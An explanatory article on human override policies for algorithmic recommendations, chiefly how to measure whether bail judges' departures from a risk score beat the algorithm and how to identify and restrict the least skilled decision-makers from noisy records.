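# Human oversight policies for algorithmic decisions: automation, override rights and limits on the least skilled

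## What an override policy decides

A human oversight policy for algorithmic decisions sets out when a person may overrule a computer's recommendation. Courts use such recommendations to decide who waits for trial at home, and child-protection agencies use them to decide which calls to investigate. Hospitals, employers and retailers use them for diagnoses, job offers and stock orders. In most of these settings a person still makes the final decision. Organisations hope that this person will catch the algorithm's errors and add facts that it lacks. People do this, but they also bring back the bias and inconsistency that led to the algorithm's adoption, often within the same organisation.

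A bail judge has a narrow legal task, which is to release most people before trial while limiting how many miss court or are arrested again. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic US city where the judge receives a short report on each defendant. In the example they reproduce, the defendant scores 4 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest and 5 out of 6 for the risk of failing to appear. The algorithm recommends release, on condition that the defendant reports in person to the pretrial services agency. The report also describes the defendant as homeless and charged with endangering the welfare of children. An agency officer has added a note in favour of detention, citing a threat to the community, signs of mental illness, and the defendant being already out on pretrial release for similar charges.

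The judge generally decides from this document, before a video hearing that tends to last less than five minutes. She may follow or reject the recommendation for any reason.

The judge is the **decision-maker**, the person who receives the algorithm's recommendation and is allowed to make the final decision. If she detains this defendant, that is an **override**, a decision by a person that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. In a harsh override, she detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, and in a lenient one, she releases someone it recommended detaining. The officer's note is advice, and it leads to an override only if the judge acts on it.

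The defendant's homelessness is **private information**, meaning a fact that the human decision-maker can see and the algorithm does not use. The term is slightly misleading, since anyone who reads the report can see the fact. The algorithm in this city uses information such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions, pending charges and parole status. It does not use the defendant's address, race or gender, the detailed description of the charge, or the officer's note.

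The defendant's homelessness may help to predict whether he will miss court, since a person with no address can easily miss a reminder of a court date. But the criminal history in the score may already account for most of that risk, in which case a judge who adds more for homelessness counts the same thing twice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, formalise this problem by writing the algorithm's prediction as $f(X)$ and the judge's as $g(X, U, \varepsilon)$. $X$ is the recorded facts, $U$ is case-specific facts outside the algorithm's data, such as an expression of remorse, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or an irrelevant bit of demeanour. Nothing in the report labels a fact as $U$ or $\varepsilon$, so the judge has to sort them herself, and people differ a good deal in how well they do it.

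The same dispute arises outside the courts. Amazon's warehouse managers have complained that the company's staffing software does not account for urgency or the strengths of particular employees, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*. The company reportedly plans stricter controls that would reduce their manual overrides. The managers plainly have information the software lacks, but their complaints don't show whether they use it well.

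### Two reasons to override

Suppose the judge does detain the homeless defendant. She may agree with the algorithm's assessment of the defendant's risk relative to others but want fewer people at that level of risk to go free. That is a **threshold preference**, the level of risk a person accepts before refusing or detaining. The algorithm's designers had to choose a threshold too. In this city, a score of 6 for new arrests produces a recommendation to detain, and any lower score produces a recommendation to release, with or without regular check-ins. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly call the choice of threshold normative. A stricter threshold frees fewer people who will do harm but jails more who would have done none, and no amount of data can determine how much of one error to accept in order to reduce the other.

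Alternatively, she may think that the algorithm has misranked this defendant and that the person is riskier than others with the same score. This is a factual claim that can be right or wrong.

A hypothetical example with four defendants shows why the difference matters. The algorithm ranks them A, B, C, D, from least to most risky, and recommends releasing A, B and C and detaining D. Suppose that only C would commit misconduct (miss court or be arrested again) if released, though no court could know this.

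| Judge | Releases | Misconduct among those released | Algorithm, releasing the same number | Effect of the judge's discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1: same ranking, stricter threshold | A, B | 0 of 2 | A, B: 0 of 2 | None |
| Judge 2: different ranking | A, B, D | 0 of 3 | A, B, C: 1 of 3 | Better |
| Judge 3: different ranking | A, C | 1 of 2 | A, B: 0 of 2 | Worse |

Judge 1 had no failures, while the algorithm's recommendations would have led to one failure in three releases. But the court could have had the same result without her by moving the algorithm's cut-off down one place. Any judge who keeps the algorithm's order must release the same people as the algorithm would if it released that number, so her misconduct rate must also be the same. Only a change in the order can make the decisions more or less accurate at a given release rate. Judges 2 and 3 both changed the order,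 which made Judge 2's decisions more accurate and Judge 3's less accurate.

Judges 1 and 3 each made a single override, both harsh, and each released two people. An auditor who counted overrides or compared release rates would find the two judges identical.

**Override skill** is therefore how much better or worse outcomes are under a person's decisions than under the algorithm at the same overall rate of approval or release. Angelova and colleagues write it for judge $j$ as

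$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

where $M_j$ is the share of the judge's released defendants who commit misconduct, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the share that would do so if the algorithm released the same proportion of defendants, starting from the lowest risk. The term $s(j)$ is the score cut-off that produces that proportion. A positive $\Delta_j$ means that the judge's discretion made decisions less accurate, and a negative one means that it made them more accurate. They are careful to say that this is one benchmark among several. One could also ask what would happen if the judge, once given the algorithm's ranking, chose a new release rate to go with it.

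A judge can rank defendants differently from the algorithm without using any private information. For example, she may think parole status deserves more weight than the algorithm gives it. This could be reasonable, because many bail algorithms, including this one, are deliberately simple and add up points for a handful of facts. Her reweighting could improve the formula or make it worse.

The definition requires known outcomes for people the judge turned down and an agreed aim for the decision, and real settings do not always provide both. C's misconduct is stipulated in the table, but a court that detains C never learns what C would have done. This is the problem of **selective labels**, in which the decision itself causes outcomes to be missing. The aim is settled for bail judges in this city, who may consider only the risk of misconduct, so more misconduct at the same release rate counts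 as worse work. A sentencing judge may also weigh retribution and deterrence, so a low "skill" score could simply mean that she was pursuing something the algorithm does not predict. Even in bail, a judge might care much more about new violence than about missed hearings. Anyone who wants to apply the measure to child protection or hiring first has to settle what counts as a good outcome.

Threshold and skill are distinct, but in practice they do not vary independently. The clearest evidence comes from a study by David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu of 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. As Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* explains, radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases on average. They would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in caution. The likely reason is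 that less skilled radiologists, knowing that a missed pneumonia is much worse than unnecessary antibiotics, sensibly set a lower threshold for diagnosis but still miss more cases.

The three researchers then simulated some policies. Setting one fixed threshold for everybody made outcomes worse, because it stopped the weaker radiologists from compensating for their lower skill. Fitting thresholds to each radiologist's skill helped modestly. Raising the bottom quarter of radiologists to the 25th percentile of skill helped far more. The numbers do not carry over to override policies, because they come from a model and no algorithm was making recommendations in those hospitals. But the warning still applies that an unusual rate of decisions may be a symptom of low skill, which forcing the rate back to normal does not improve.

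### The options

An organisation that lets an algorithm make recommendations has roughly six policies to choose from.

1. Full automation: the algorithm's output is the decision in every case.
2. Free override: any decision-maker may overrule the algorithm in any case.
3. Selective automation: the algorithm decides some cases, usually those where it is confident, and people decide the rest.
4. Override caps or approval: people may overrule the algorithm only a limited number of times in a period or a batch of cases, or only with a second person's consent.
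5. Person-specific rules: a decision-maker's override rights depend on her measured skill.
6. Training: the organisation leaves override rights alone and tries to improve the way people use them.

The bail judges work under free override, which keeps all their useful private information and all their mistakes. Full automation discards both, so its results are only as good as the algorithm, which can do worse than a judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a comparison by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known American bail tool, had a higher error rate than judges working alone and were needlessly harsh in imposing cash bail. Software can also malfunction. Staff at a child-maltreatment hotline, the subject of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), needed a supervisor's approval to override, but they still departed more often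 from the scores that were wrong. Full automation would have applied those wrong scores unchanged. In some fields, the law also requires that a person be able to intervene.

The middle options require the organisation to know different things. Selective automation requires knowing in which cases the algorithm is reliable and in which people add something. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) concluded in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that the best policy in their setting was to automate the cases where the algorithm was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people who could see its prediction. An organisation can also choose which cases to automate by predicting where people will do badly. In the first experiment of *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, a company blocked its staff's price changes on products where those changes were forecast to perform poorly, and its profits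 rose significantly.

Person-specific rules require knowledge about people, which is harder to get and more awkward to act on. A cap requires less of this knowledge. It limits the number of overrides and lets each person choose where to use them, so it relies on people being able to tell their strong disagreements from their weak ones. Somebody whose confidence is unrelated to her accuracy will make fewer bad overrides under a cap, but her remaining overrides will be no better. Requiring approval adds a second opinion, whose value depends on who gives it.

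Nothing stops an organisation from combining these. A court could automate release for the lowest scores, cap overrides on the remainder, and train everybody.

### Why the average can mislead

Choosing an override policy is harder because decision-makers differ in skill. If they were all equally skilled, it would be enough to measure the average effect of overrides, then automate if it was harmful and leave people free to override if it was helpful. In the bail study, the judges did worse than the algorithm on average, but about 10% of them beat it.

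Suppose ten judges hear equal numbers of cases and release equal shares of defendants. Nine have misconduct rates 2 percentage points above the algorithm's at the same release rate, and the tenth has a rate 4 points below it. The judges' average is then 1.4 points above the algorithm's rate, so full automation would reduce misconduct across the court, but it would raise misconduct by 4 points in the tenth judge's cases. If the court instead withdraws override rights only from the nine, overall misconduct falls to 0.4 points below the algorithm's rate, which is 1.8 points lower than when all ten judges can override.

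Automating everything delivers 1.4 of the 1.8 points, so a court can get most of that gain without knowing who its best judge is. To get the other 0.4, it has to identify her. If it picks the wrong judge and leaves one of the nine free instead, it ends up 0.2 points worse off than if it had automated everything. Person-specific rules become more worthwhile when the skilled minority is larger or more gifted, and less so when records are shorter or noisier.

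Other research supports the same conclusion, though not all of it concerns algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report Rambachan's analysis of another set of bail decisions, in which at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Giving the algorithm the decisions where these errors occurred was an improvement under every policy preference he considered, while giving it all the decisions was an improvement only under some. In medicine, Angelova and colleagues cite work by Abaluck and others on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, which found that many doctors' departures from treatment guidelines were no better than chance. They also cite Finkelstein and others, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Departing from a rule seems to reflect expertise in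 some people and error in others, and the departure alone does not show which.

Angelova and colleagues conclude that there is not necessarily "a single correct human oversight policy", because the effect of any policy depends on the predictive abilities of the people under it. They leave for later work the question that a designer of such a policy faces: how to raise people's skill by studying what the best of them do and, where that fails, how to constrain the least skilled. One reason to try raising skill first is that a constraint on a weak judge removes her good overrides along with her bad ones, while better judgement would keep the good ones. But training takes time and may fail, and the court goes on hearing cases in the meantime. Angelova and colleagues have since published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies*, and the question is still open.

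## Measuring whether a person's overrides beat the algorithm

Override skill, $\Delta_j$, is a judge's misconduct rate minus the algorithm's at the same release rate. A court can calculate the judge's rate from its own records, but it has to estimate the algorithm's, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge kept in jail. Nearly all the difficulty of measuring $\Delta_j$ is in making that estimate.

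### A worked example

Suppose a judge hears 100 cases and releases 80 people, 12 of whom commit misconduct. Her misconduct rate, $M_j$, is 15%. The algorithm's rate is based on the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores among the same 100. The judge released 70 of those 80 and detained the other 10. She also released 10 people with higher scores. Seven of the 70 committed misconduct, as did 5 of the 10 with higher scores.

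That leaves the 10 low scorers she detained. If 3 of them would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate, $M_{s(j)}$, is 10 out of 80, and

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)} = 15\% - 12.5\% = +2.5 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The 70 shared releases cancel out, so the result depends only on the people she swapped. Her swaps added 5 failures and avoided 3, a net increase of 2 failures in 80 releases.

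The 3 is invented, though. A real court would know everything else in this example but would have no idea how those 10 people would have behaved, and the answer changes completely with the guess:

| Detained low scorers who would have committed misconduct | Algorithm's rate | $\Delta_j$ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 8.75% | +6.25 |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | +5 |
| 3 of 10 | 12.5% | +2.5 |
| 5 of 10 | 15% | 0 |
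| 10 of 10 | 21.25% | −6.25 |

### Selective labels

Of the algorithm's 80 people, 70 went free and 10% of those 70 failed. The court has no outcomes for the other 10. If it assumes that they would have failed at the same rate, it gets the second row and concludes that the judge is 5 points worse than the algorithm.

This would be fair only if she had picked those 10 without regard to their risk. If she judges risk well, she jailed them because something in the report worried her, and they are riskier than the 70 she released. The shortcut then scores the algorithm only on the safer defendants, which makes the judge look worse than she is. If the true number is 3, the shortcut doubles her shortfall.

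Angelova and colleagues write the error down exactly. Let $Y^*$ equal 1 for a person who would commit misconduct if released, let $a$ be the risk score, and let $D = 1$ for people who went free. The shortcut gives the true $\Delta_j$ plus a bias of

$$E[Y^* \mid a \le s(j)] - E[Y^* \mid a \le s(j),\, D = 1],$$

which is the misconduct rate of everybody at or below the cut-off minus the rate of those released. In the example it is 12.5% minus 10%. The bias can also run the other way. If judges tend to jail the safer of the low scorers, the shortcut flatters them.

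A bigger sample doesn't help, because the extra cases have the same gap. Matching each detained person with a released one of the same age, record and charge doesn't help much either. The judge may have acted on something outside those records, and the court wants to know whether she does that well.

### Using other judges' decisions to fill the gap

Some of the people one judge jails would have been released by another. If the court assigns cases more or less at random, all its judges see the same mix of defendants, and the true misconduct rate among everyone below a given risk cut-off is the same in each caseload. A judge who released all of those people would reveal that rate directly, because none of their outcomes would be missing. Few courts have such a judge for every cut-off, so Angelova and colleagues estimate the rate from the judges who come closest to releasing everyone below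 it.

1. Fix the outcome, and keep only cases in which the decision-maker had a real choice. The outcome in the bail study is any missed hearing or new arrest before the case ends. The researchers dropped 2,144 cases in which a separate legal hold would have kept the defendant in jail whatever the judge decided. They also dropped judges with fewer than 100 cases.
2. Check that cases reach people nearly at random. This court sat day and night, with about 60 judges in rotation. A core group covered the daytime shifts while others took nights, weekends and holidays, so a Saturday-night judge may see different defendants from a Tuesday-morning one. The researchers therefore adjusted every judge's rates for shift and period. After that adjustment, lenient and strict judges had similar defendants (a joint test gave p = 0.28), though the balance was less convincing among people the algorithm recommended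 detaining (p = 0.06).
3. Pick one score cut-off and look only at defendants at or below it. For each judge, work out the share of them she released and the misconduct rate among those released, and plot her as a point. Fit a line through all the judges' points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Its height there estimates the misconduct rate of everybody at or below the cut-off, which is the rate the algorithm would get by releasing exactly those people. For defendants with a recommendation of release, the answer was 13.8%, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.8 points.
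4. Repeat this for other cut-offs and join the results into a curve. The researchers used nine. The strictest would release 69% of defendants, with a misconduct rate of 11.5%, and the loosest would release everybody, with a rate of 14.7%.
5. Read the curve at each judge's own release rate and subtract. At 83%, the average release rate in this court, the curve stands at about 13.5%. A judge who released 83% and had a misconduct rate of 17% would have a $\Delta_j$ of about +3.5 points.
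6. Allow for luck before counting how many judges beat the algorithm. In the raw estimates, 76% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and after correction the share was 90%. It rises because chance scatters the estimates in both directions. When most judges are truly a little worse than the algorithm, more of them stray over the line into looking better than stray the other way. The correction assumes that true skill and the errors both follow bell curves. A second method with a looser assumption about skill gave 92%.

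Many earlier studies with randomly assigned judges assume that a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would, plus some more. That assumption cannot hold if judges differ in how well they rank people, and this method does not require it. The method instead assumes that the average relationship between release rates and misconduct rates across judges continues up to a release rate of 100%.

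### What the bail study found

The study covers arraignments at the city's main jail from October 2016 to March 2020, when the pandemic interrupted use of the algorithm. After exclusions, the sample includes 37,855 cases, 27,503 defendants and 62 judges.

The National Bureau of Economic Research's short summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that the judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. They rejected 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Because the algorithm seldom recommended detention, the two kinds of override were similar in number, with 3,784 people jailed against its advice and 3,142 released against it.

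On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm at the same release rates (standard error 0.5). That is a sizeable gap when 15.9% of released defendants commit misconduct. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1 points), and 10% did better. Misconduct rates also varied widely between judges. The rate for a judge near the top of the range was 6.6 points higher than for one near the bottom, though some of that spread is luck.

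The most quoted result is that 69% of judges did worse than random release (standard error 14.1 points). Random release here means a lottery over all defendants that ignores the score. However many people the lottery frees, their misconduct rate is the rate for the whole population, which the researchers estimate at 14.7%. The judges' rate was 15.9%, so releasing everybody would have lowered the misconduct rate. But perhaps 600 more defendants would have committed misconduct over the period, because many more people would have been free to do so.

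An estimated 10% of judges beat the algorithm, but the estimate does not reliably identify which ones. Individual scores are noisy, though a judge's score on earlier cases partly predicts her score on later ones.

These figures are from the September 2023 working paper. Angelova and colleagues reported the same headline numbers in their December 2022 draft. They again give 90% and 10% in the abstract of the *Review of Economic Studies* version, where they describe most judges' overrides as "no better than random".

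The benchmark throughout is the simple points system the judges saw. A more sophisticated machine-learning model built from the same facts cut misconduct by a further 0.4 points on average, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95%. A poor algorithm would make the same judges look skilled, so an organisation that replaces its software has to measure everyone again.

### How much rests on the extrapolation

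Without the extrapolation, the data show only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The share is 0% if every detained defendant would have committed misconduct on release, and 98% if none would have.

There are good reasons to trust the extended line for a short distance. The judges' release rates ran from just above 70% to over 95%, so the line does not have to go far beyond the most lenient judge. At the lower cut-offs, at least one judge generally released everybody, so no extension was needed. To be more cautious, the researchers also followed the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, and assumed first the best and then the worst about everyone left over. The share of judges doing worse than the algorithm stayed between 87% and 90%. This is the most reassuring of their checks because it replaces the riskiest part of the method,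 extending the line beyond the data, with bounds.

Other checks changed the shape of the line, the adjustment for shifts, the definition of misconduct or the group of defendants:

| Version | Worse than the algorithm (standard error) | Worse than random release (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% (6.1) | 69% (14.1) |
| Curved line instead of straight | 98% (5.7) | 92% (15.9) |
| No adjustment for shift and period | 97% (7.1) | 41% (16.4) |
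| Missed hearings only | 76% (6.5) | 20% (13.1) |
| New arrests only | 89% (5.9) | 84% (12.3) |
| New violent arrests only | 94% (6.1) | 92% (12.7) |
| Misconduct weighted by social cost | 91% (6.1) | 80% (13.2) |
| Felony cases only | 78% (6.4) | 14% (12.8) |

In every version, at least three-quarters of judges do worse than the algorithm. The share who do worse than random release is much less certain, ranging from 14% to 92% across versions. The judges' average rate is only 1.2 points above the rate under random release, which has a standard error of 1 point, so a small change in that estimate moves many judges from one side of it to the other. Even the main estimate of 69% has a range of about 41% to 97% at two standard errors either side. It is fairly safe to conclude that most of these judges did worse than the algorithm. The claim that most did worse than random release, which is also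 prominent in the published abstract, deserves much less confidence.

Rough arithmetic with the study's averages is another test of the line. Of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, the judges freed 28,208, about 14% of whom committed misconduct, and jailed the other 3,784. If the rate for the two groups together is 13.8%, as the straight line implies, then only about 9% of those jailed would have committed misconduct, which means the judges jailed people who were safer on average than those they released.

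That is surprising, because the people they jailed had longer records on average and more often had a warning from the pretrial officer. The estimate for this small group is also very imprecise, with a standard error of about 7 points. The curved line implies a figure below 1%, which is hard to believe, so the 98% and 92% from that line should not count as extra support.

The judges probably did worse than the algorithm on average, even if the extrapolation is fairly inaccurate, though the gap may be smaller than 2.4 points. If the jailed defendants had been exactly as risky as the freed ones, the algorithm's rate would be about 14.4%, still 1.5 points below the judges' rate. For the judges to match the algorithm on average, about 27% of the people they jailed against its advice would have to have been future offenders or absentees, nearly twice the rate among those they freed.

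### Whether the judges were aiming at the measured outcome

$\Delta_j$ measures skill only if the person was trying to improve the outcome used to calculate it. The law gives these judges a single aim, but a judge who cared mainly about preventing violence would still score badly on a measure that counts missed hearings and violence equally.

The results in the table largely rule out that worry. The judges do no better on violent arrests alone, or when each kind of misconduct is weighted by its cost to society. More than 90% of the judges the researchers had classed as likely low-skilled still did worse than the algorithm on the cost-weighted measure. The judges come closest to the algorithm on missed hearings. This may be because the study ranks defendants by their score for new arrests, which triggers a recommendation to detain but is poorly suited to predicting missed hearings.

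Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial gaps, the opposite of the pattern expected if less accurate judges were accepting more misconduct to treat racial groups equally. About a third of all judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm. The researchers also repeated the main analysis by defendants' race, age, education and seriousness of charge, in case some judges were favouring a particular group. At least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in each subgroup.

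Judges respond to pressures that have nothing to do with the defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. A judge's record may therefore reflect the timing of her elections as well as her skill.

Money bail also complicates the measure. The study counts defendants who pay bail as released and those who cannot pay as detained. Of the high scorers released despite a recommendation to detain, 82% were released on money bail. What looks like a judge's ranking of defendants by risk may therefore partly reflect who could raise the money.

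The broadest objection is that misconduct is too narrow a measure. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* raises this objection to Rambachan's bail research, which it describes as looking only at whether released people turn up for their next court date. In the same article, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil argues that algorithms address simple questions and often leave out more important ones. Angelova and colleagues use a broader outcome that includes new arrests, but an arrest is an imperfect sign of a crime. The objection is weaker against a measure of how well judges do their legal task than against a claim about what that task should be. It is stronger outside bail. For example, if a child-protection agency scored its staff only on later injuries, needlessly removing a child from its family would not count against them.

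### Without random assignment

Many organisations give the hardest cases to the most experienced people, which rules out the method above. Where managers control the allocation, the easiest remedy is to start assigning cases at random among people on the same shift. Every case still has a human decision-maker. But extending the line also requires many decision-makers, some of them very lenient. An office with five caseworkers has only five points, too few for a usable line, so it has to find the missing outcomes another way.

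Sometimes an organisation later learns the right answer whatever the person decided. A shop learns roughly how much of a product customers wanted whether or not a worker changed the order, except when the shelf ran empty. A patient sent home with undiagnosed pneumonia will often come back. If outcomes are known for every case, the organisation can calculate $\Delta_j$ without random assignment by applying the algorithm's ranking to the person's own cases and counting the errors. A hard caseload then raises both the person's error rate and the algorithm's. It can still distort comparisons between colleagues, because an algorithm may do worse on hard cases and leave more room for improvement.

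If the right decision never becomes clear, or takes years to, the organisation can ask for a blind second review. Reviewers receive a sample of files with all the private information the first person had, but without that person's name or decision, or the algorithm's recommendation. The sample should include cases in which the first person followed the algorithm, so that reviewers cannot assume every file contains a dispute. This method measures agreement with the reviewers, so it is only as reliable as their judgment. If nine in ten people in an office do worse than the algorithm, a panel drawn from that office will approve many bad overrides. It makes sense to test the reviewers first on old cases with known outcomes.

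The most direct approach is for the organisation to follow the algorithm in a small share of the person's overrides, picked by lottery after she records her decisions. In the worked example, this would supply outcomes for some of the 10 people whose behaviour nobody could observe. She must know that the lottery exists but not which cases it will pick, or she may take less care over them.

Such a lottery gives a more precise estimate for an office than for one person. If the worked example had 2,000 cases, with 200 low scorers jailed, carrying out the algorithm's recommendation in a tenth of those 200 would give 20 outcomes. If the true rate is 30%, the estimate has a standard error of about 10 points, which adds an error of about 1.3 points to a $\Delta_j$ of 2.5. The bail judges averaged only about 600 cases each, so the errors in their individual estimates would be larger.

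The lottery also misses some people when the judge is more lenient than the algorithm's designers. To match her release rate, the algorithm must be set to release more people, including some for whom it originally recommended jail and she agreed. The lottery leaves them out because it covers only the cases where she overrode the algorithm.

Releasing a defendant by lot after a judge has called him dangerous would be hard to defend and in many places unlawful. A lottery is easier to justify for stock orders, interview invitations and small loans. An organisation can restrict the lottery to overrides where a mistake would do little harm, but it then learns about skill only in those cases, and a person who overrides well in them may not do so when a mistake would do more harm.

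## Identifying the least skilled from noisy records

A court that wants to restrict only its weakest judges has to identify them, and the bail study's estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise for that. Angelova and colleagues can correct for the typical amount of luck across the 62 judges without knowing which judges were lucky.

### Separating skill from luck

Suppose 16% of the people a judge releases commit misconduct in the long run. Out of 500 releases, roughly the average for a judge in the study, she should expect 80 people to commit misconduct, but 72 or 88 would be unremarkable because the number depends on which defendants happen to come before her. This **sampling error** gives her measured misconduct rate a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. True skill seems to vary between judges by a similar amount, so ranking judges by measured scores mixes skill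 with luck. The judges at the top and bottom will tend to be those with short records.

The usual remedy is **shrinkage**, which pulls a noisy estimate for one person towards the group average, by more when that person's record is short. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, a review of how economists rate teachers, schools and hospitals, give the standard formula. Applied to override skill, it is

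$$\Delta_j^* = w_j\,\hat\Delta_j + (1-w_j)\,\mu, \qquad w_j = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s_j^2}$$

where $\hat\Delta_j$ is the judge's measured score, $s_j$ is its standard error, $\mu$ is the group average and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true skill across the group. The weight $w_j$ is the share of the adjusted estimate that comes from the judge's own record.

The following numbers are invented but resemble the bail court's. The group average is +2.4 points (worse than the algorithm), the true spread is 2.0 and each judge's standard error is 1.6. A court can't observe the true spread directly, but it can estimate it by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured scores. Here that is 6.56 - 2.56 = 4, the square of 2.0. The weight is 4 / 6.56, or 0.61.

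A judge with a measured score of −1.0, which looks better than the algorithm, has an adjusted estimate of 0.61 × (−1.0) + 0.39 × 2.4, or about +0.3. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1.25 points, so she has a 60% chance of being worse than the algorithm. Her record alone would have suggested only 27%. The chance is higher because 88% of judges in this court are truly worse than the algorithm, so a slightly good record is more likely to belong to a mediocre judge who was lucky than to a good one.

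A judge with a measured score of +5.0 has an adjusted estimate of about +4.0 and a more than 99% chance of being worse than the algorithm. The court can be confident that she is worse, even though it has no more data on her than on the first judge.

Longer records help, but slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many cases:

| Cases heard (illustrative) | Standard error | Weight on own record | Measured −1.0: adjusted estimate, chance of being worse than the algorithm | Measured +5.0: adjusted estimate, chance of being worse than the algorithm |
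|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.20 | +1.7, 83% | +2.9, 95% |
| 600 | 1.6 | 0.61 | +0.3, 60% | +4.0, over 99% |
| 2,400 | 0.8 | 0.86 | −0.5, 24% | +4.6, over 99% |

Shrinkage can also change the judges' ranking, in which lower scores are better. A judge with 100 cases and a measured score of +7.0 ranks below a judge with 600 cases and a measured score of +5.0. After adjustment, the first judge's estimate is +3.3 and the second's is +4.0, so the first ranks higher.

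In school data from Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, Hull and Kolesár estimate that shrinkage reduced the average squared error of the schools' ratings by 24% for elementary schools and 55% for middle schools. But the adjusted estimate is less accurate than the raw one for anyone whose true skill is more than $\sqrt{2 + s_j^2/\sigma^2}$ standard deviations from the group average. In the worked example, this applies to roughly one in ten judges, those whose true scores are better than about −0.85 or worse than about +5.65. A judge who truly beats the algorithm by 2 points, a true score of −2, would on average receive an adjusted estimate of only −0.3.

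This is awkward for an override policy, because shrinkage most underrates the judges who are most worth leaving alone. It makes sense to use adjusted estimates to sort a whole staff, and the raw score with its margin of error in a dispute about one person, such as an appeal. Hull and Kolesár likewise say that estimating one particular teacher's effect doesn't require shrinkage.

The simple formula also assumes that skill is unrelated to the length of a judge's record. If the bail court's occasional judges are better or worse than its core group, pulling every judge's estimate towards a single average will misjudge both groups. A court with enough judges in each group could calculate a separate average for each.

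### Where to put the cut-off

Shrinkage gives the court a probability for each judge, and somebody still has to decide how high it must be before she loses her override rights. That depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose restricting a good overrider is $C$ times as costly as trusting a bad one. If $p$ is the probability that a judge is worse than the algorithm, restricting her is worthwhile when $p$ is greater than $(1-p)C$, or

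$$p > \frac{C}{1+C}.$$

Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, derive the same cut-off for picking the best members of a group from noisy scores. The cut-off is 50% if restricting a good overrider is as bad as trusting a bad one, and 90% if it is nine times as bad.

The table applies three cut-offs to the worked example, with 600 cases per judge:

| Cut-off | Implied cost ratio | Restrict if measured score is above | Share of judges restricted | Chance of restricting a judge who truly beats the algorithm by 1 point | Chance of trusting a judge who is truly 2.4 points worse |
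|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | −1.5 | 94% | 63% | 1% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +1.1 | 70% | 10% | 21% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +3.2 | 37% | under 1% | 70% |

No cut-off avoids both mistakes with records of this length. The 50% rule restricts most of the mildly good judges, and the 99% rule leaves most of the ordinary bad ones unrestricted.

Mistakes of the same kind vary in seriousness, but the cost ratio treats them as equal. Trusting the judge whose adjusted estimate is +0.3 would lead to about 3 extra failures per 1,000 releases, compared with about 40 for the judge at +4.0. Mistakes therefore matter least for the judges who are hardest to classify, so a court could reasonably start with the judges who are easy to classify and leave the rest alone while their records grow.

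A court that cared only about misconduct would restrict any judge whose adjusted estimate is above zero, which here is the same as a 50% cut-off. The argument for a stricter test is that restriction also removes a check on software faults and may drive away staff. It also stops the court from learning more about the judge, unless she keeps recording what she would have decided.

"Least skilled" can also mean the bottom tenth of the office, which is much harder to identify. Gu and Koenker find that when measurement error is about as large as the true spread of ability, even an ideal rule for picking the top tenth is right only about half the time. The same is true of the bottom tenth. In the worked example, a little over half of the judges with the worst tenth of measured scores are truly in the bottom tenth. Nearly all of them are worse than the algorithm, though, since a judge needs a measured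 score of about +5.7 to fall in that group. A rule that restricts people who are probably worse than the algorithm will therefore make fewer mistakes than one that restricts a fixed share of the staff, and it won't restrict anyone merely because their colleagues are better.

### What "high-skill" means in the bail study

Angelova and colleagues used a 90% cut-off to divide their judges. They call a judge "low-skill" if she has at least a 90% chance of being worse than the algorithm, and "high-skill" if her chance is below 90%. This produced 43 low-skill and 19 high-skill judges. (In the worked example, the same rule would put 70% of judges in the low-skill group, almost exactly the study's proportion.)

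The high-skill label is easy to misread, because a judge with an 85% chance of being worse than the algorithm gets it. If 10% of the 62 judges actually beat the algorithm, about six do, so at least 13 of the 19 judges labeled high-skill probably do not. In the worked example, a judge with a measured score of +1.0 would get the label. So would a new judge with no cases, since her chance of being worse than the algorithm is the group's 88%.

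Short records probably explain some of the labels. The high-skill judges heard about 420 cases each on average, and the low-skill judges about 700. A shorter record makes it harder to reach 90% certainty about any judge, although the judges who heard fewer cases may also be better.

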